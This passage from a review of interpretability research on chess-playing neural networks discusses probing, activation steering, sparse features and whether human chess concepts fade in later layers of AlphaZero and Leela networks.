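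The network may work out a puzzle's solution and still play a different move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* applied T82's policy head to the activations of each earlier layer, to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer gave the right move but the final output did not. The look-ahead experiments gave similar results on these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. The network had represented the winning line, and that information still influenced its output, but later layers replaced the right move with another.

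Most of the overruled moves were sacrifices, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves. Its late layers increasingly favoured moves that made its own king safer and reduced the opponent's threats, as measured by Stockfish 8's evaluation terms. To test whether this preference caused the network to overrule the moves, the researchers shifted the activations of one late layer in a direction that weakened the preference. The network then solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. On a general set of 10,000, the best setting solved 519 puzzles that the network had missed before and missed 129 that it had solved. Shifts in random directions had much less effect. A fair test of DeepMind's amplification experiment would need the same random-direction control.

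This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that a chess network uses human concepts. But the researchers calculated the direction from the network's output, by finding which change in activations would most affect the safety of the chosen moves, rather than taking it from a probe. The experiment shows that a preference for safe moves affects T82's play, but not that the activations a probe uses to predict king safety are responsible.

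The overruled solutions are also a reason to doubt the common assumption that a concept found by a probe determines the network's move. A concept found in AlphaZero's layer 10 may influence the final move without deciding it, and the network may even play against it.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis beyond individual squares and heads. They approximated every layer of BT4, a newer Leela transformer, as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The method resembles DeepMind's factor analysis, which left most factors in AlphaZero's later layers unexplained, but Lin and colleagues also checked their interpretations with ordinary chess rules.

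For each feature, they measured precision, the share of squares activating the feature that fit the proposed rule, and recall, the share of squares fitting the rule that activated the feature. One feature marks bishop moves with 98.7% precision and 85.8% recall. Another, already present in layer 1, marks squares where the opponent's queen threatens mate in one. Its precision is 67.0% and its recall is only 10.0%, so it misses most of these squares. In AlphaZero, mate threats instead became more predictable all the way through the network. The two results are compatible because a transformer can connect distant squares at once and one narrow feature is not the whole concept.

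Three chess players also rated the features' consistency from 1 to 5. The two kinds of feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73, while the network's individual units averaged 2.05. This suggests that a chess network can seem harder to understand than it is when researchers divide it into poorly chosen parts, and some of AlphaZero's factors may be unexplained for the same reason. However, the published list of features is only a selection, and the method has not been applied to a convolutional network like AlphaZero's.

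Lin and colleagues then removed features one at a time and measured the effect on particular moves. In their main example, White can mate in one with Qxh7+, but BT4 gives that move only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. They traced this ranking to features that put too much weight on defence around the g2 pawn. This is only one position, but the result fits the bias towards safety found in T82.

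### Do concepts fade in other networks?

In AlphaZero, Stockfish's terms for material, threats and imbalance became harder to predict from the later layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues found a similar decline in DeepMind's 270-million-parameter chess transformer, reported in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025). They tested six strategic themes, such as control of the centre and knights on protected advanced squares, at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. Their best method detected the clearest themes with around 80% to 85% accuracy in the early layers. By layer 15, accuracy had typically dropped to between 50% and 65%, where guessing would give 50%.

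The comparison with AlphaZero is limited, mainly because this transformer learned from Stockfish's evaluations rather than self-play. It also receives a candidate move along with the position, and two of the three probes read only that move's activations. By the later layers, those activations may mostly contain what is needed to judge the move, while information about the position remains elsewhere.

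The third probe read the whole layer and was not restricted to a weighted sum, so it could in principle have found concepts that later layers store in a more complicated form. Its accuracy also fell in later layers, but this is weak evidence that the information is gone, because even at its best the probe reached only 57% to 67% on standard chess, well below the simpler probes.

Lomasov and colleagues interpret the decline as a drift towards "alien" representations. A less dramatic explanation, which McGrath and colleagues also considered for AlphaZero, is that later layers drop intermediate results after using them. The probes cannot distinguish between these explanations.

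The researchers also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row. A probe fitted to ordinary games may rely on patterns that often accompany a concept rather than on the concept itself, and this concern applies to DeepMind's probes too. The abstract gives the drop in accuracy as 10% to 20%, but in the full results it was between 1 and 12 percentage points, and about 8 on average for the best method. What the probes had learned therefore mostly carried over to unfamiliar positions. DeepMind's probes have not been tested this way.

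In T30, a Leela network trained by self-play, Hammersborg and Strümke observed that pawn concepts were more strongly represented in the earlier layers, so at least some concepts seem to fade there too. In Hex, Lovering and colleagues found that concepts that could win the game at once were easiest to read in the last layers, while those that mattered only later in the game were easiest to read in the middle layers. They saw a similar difference in DeepMind's chess plots, where readability peaked in later layers for check than for imbalance. This makes sense if the last layers mainly keep what is needed to choose the next move.

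The results of Kim and colleagues don't necessarily contradict this. Their classifiers, using T78's last layer before the heads, recognised extreme values of material and threats with 93% accuracy and of imbalance with 80%, whereas DeepMind's probes could no longer predict imbalance at that point in AlphaZero. But extreme values are easy to separate: if a concept's scores follow a bell curve, a probe with an r² of only about 0.14 would sort the top and bottom 5% correctly 80% of the time, and one with an r² of about 0.34 would do so 93% of the time. The concepts could therefore have faded a great deal in T78 without lowering these accuracies much further.

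The open work supports the finding that some human concepts become harder to read in later layers. But none of these studies compared the three Stockfish terms across Leela's layers. If the terms stayed readable through the last layer of T30, the decline in AlphaZero might be specific to DeepMind's networks or its probe settings.

### New concepts

No one is known to have used an open network to try to repeat DeepMind's full search for new concepts, its test with student networks, or its trial with grandmasters.

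The nearest attempt is Poupart's study of a small Leela network. Poupart compared better and worse lines of play, as Schut and colleagues did, but generated the lines from the network's outputs instead of a full tree search. Poupart then trained a second network to describe the Leela network's activations with 2,048 features. The training encouraged one group of features to capture what the two lines had in common and another to capture the differences.

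If the second group contained planning concepts, it should help tell which kind of line a position came from. A probe that used all the features had a precision of 58% and a recall of 57%. With equal numbers of both kinds, it was right about 58% of the time, little better than guessing. In the published figures, the features for differences did slightly better than those for common content, but the paper's text states the opposite.

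Poupart chose a few features by hand and linked them to familiar ideas, such as protecting pieces and threatening with a rook. Nobody tested whether the features could teach another network or a person, or whether they were absent from human games. The study therefore neither supports nor contradicts DeepMind's claim to have found new concepts. The weak results may be due to the different method or the smaller network.

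Lomasov and colleagues adapted a different part of DeepMind's work, the calculation of concept vectors, and applied it to themes that people had already labelled. They looked for the vector v that minimizes

λ‖v‖₁ + average of max(0, v·r⁻ − v·r⁺)

where r⁺ and r⁻ are activations for positions with and without the theme. The second term adds a cost whenever the wrong position scores higher. The vectors were right in up to 86% of cases on standard chess. This supports DeepMind's finding that the approach can recover known themes, since both groups used the Strategic Test Suite.

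Like DeepMind's formula, the one Lomasov and colleagues printed has a vector of zeros as its best solution. Here the researchers published their code, so outsiders can look up how they avoided that solution.

T30 has most of what a fuller repeat would need: a strong network, earlier checkpoints that could serve as students, and a search anyone can run. Finding no teachable concepts there would not refute the AlphaZero study, so researchers could learn more by testing the method itself. For example, they could swap the better and worse lines at random before calculating the vectors. If just as many vectors still passed the filters for teachability and novelty, passing would be poor evidence of a concept in any network, including AlphaZero.
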